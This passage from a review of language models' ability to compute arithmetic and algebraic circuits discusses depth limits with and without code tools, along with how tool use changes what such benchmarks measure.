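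Researchers can also use the known graph to settle disputes about what a network's solutions mean. Ye and colleagues found that their networks almost never computed a quantity they didn't need, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues pointed out that the training questions always asked for the quantity at the end of the chain, so a network could get the same result by working towards the end. They kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and most of these steps led towards the old question. The networks do have a habit of working towards the end of the chain, but they mostly adapted to the new question, since about 90% of the solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

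### Reasoning models without tools

In the same Perspective, Ito and colleagues thought it unlikely that language models of the time could compute arbitrary circuits out of the box. This is a safe claim if it covers circuits of any size, because every model has a limit on how much it can write. But it was already doubtful for circuits of moderate size when the article appeared in August 2025. In Zhou and colleagues' tests that February, DeepSeek-R1 had averaged 94% on the hardest type of problem with up to 30 operations.

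More recent tests still find a limit, though many use logic instead of arithmetic. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests models on yes-or-no deduction problems, where guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was competitive with it up to depth 12, got much worse between depths 14 and 16, and was close to guessing at depth 22. Several other models were near chance soon after depth 10. For arithmetic, *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) found that accuracy fell consistently as procedures got longer and referred back to earlier results, but it did not test commercial frontier models.

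So the expectation holds in a weaker form. Unaided models do fail on deep enough problems, but the depth at which they fail has increased a lot since GPT-4 struggled with three-digit multiplication. The newest models may already do better than the deduction results suggest, and a chain of deductions of depth 16 does not take the same amount of work as an arithmetic expression of depth 16.

### What changes when a model can run code

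Many language models can now write a program, run it and read the result. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, compared twelve models with and without such tools on puzzles that require a sequence of moves to rearrange items into a target order. A simple search program solves these puzzles in less than a tenth of a second. The models solved 17% to 42% of them without tools and 76% to 94% with tools.

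Guo and colleagues attribute the failures to a limit of the transformer design, in which attention becomes less focused as the solution gets longer. Further training on ideal solutions improved accuracy by less than three percentage points, which supports this explanation. But the loss of focus they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that their model requires. They attribute the rest to another change in attention, which they did not measure independently.

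Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, came closer to algebraic circuits. Their problems use the field that contains only 0 and 1, where $1 + 1 = 0$. A hidden polynomial is a sum of products, and the model has to find the next product from the earlier ones and some data. Suppose the polynomial begins

$$a_1 v_1 v_2 + a_2 v_2 v_4 + a_3 \cdot (\text{unknown product}),$$

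and one row of data has $a_1 = a_2 = a_3 = 1$, $v = (1, 1, 0, 1)$ and the total 1. Both known terms equal 1, so they cancel, and the unknown product must be 1. Since $v_3$ is 0 in this row, it can't be one of the factors. Several such rows narrow the possibilities down to a single product.

The earlier terms mask the data. The more of them there are, the more random each row looks without them, so the model can't skip the calculation. Koplow and colleagues generated the products independently, so the earlier terms alone don't help predict the next one either.

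Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms increased, and smaller models failed at fewer terms than frontier models. Koplow and colleagues saw no collapse in either group when the models could write and run code. They call the number of known terms "depth", but it is closer to circuit size, because a balanced sum of 32 products needs only five levels of addition. The results therefore show that models lose accuracy as the amount of exact calculation grows, but they do not show that long chains of dependent steps are the cause.

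Letting a model run code changes what a circuit problem measures. To evaluate ((3+2)×7) modulo 10, a model with a Python interpreter only needs to copy the expression into a program, so an expression of depth 30 is no harder than one of depth 3, apart from the extra length to copy. The score measures whether the model chose to use the tool and copied correctly. Word problems require more of the model, which has to work out the calculation before it can write the program. In Koplow and colleagues' task, it has to devise a method for finding the missing product.

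To prevent models from relying on calculators, Ito and colleagues use problems with variables, such as identity testing and expansion. This works if the tool only handles numbers, but a model with a Python interpreter and SymPy can solve these problems with the same call that produces the answer key. Scores with and without code are therefore best reported separately. Circuit problems measure how much exact calculation a model can carry out in its own text when it can't run code, and whether it can turn a problem into a correct program when it can.
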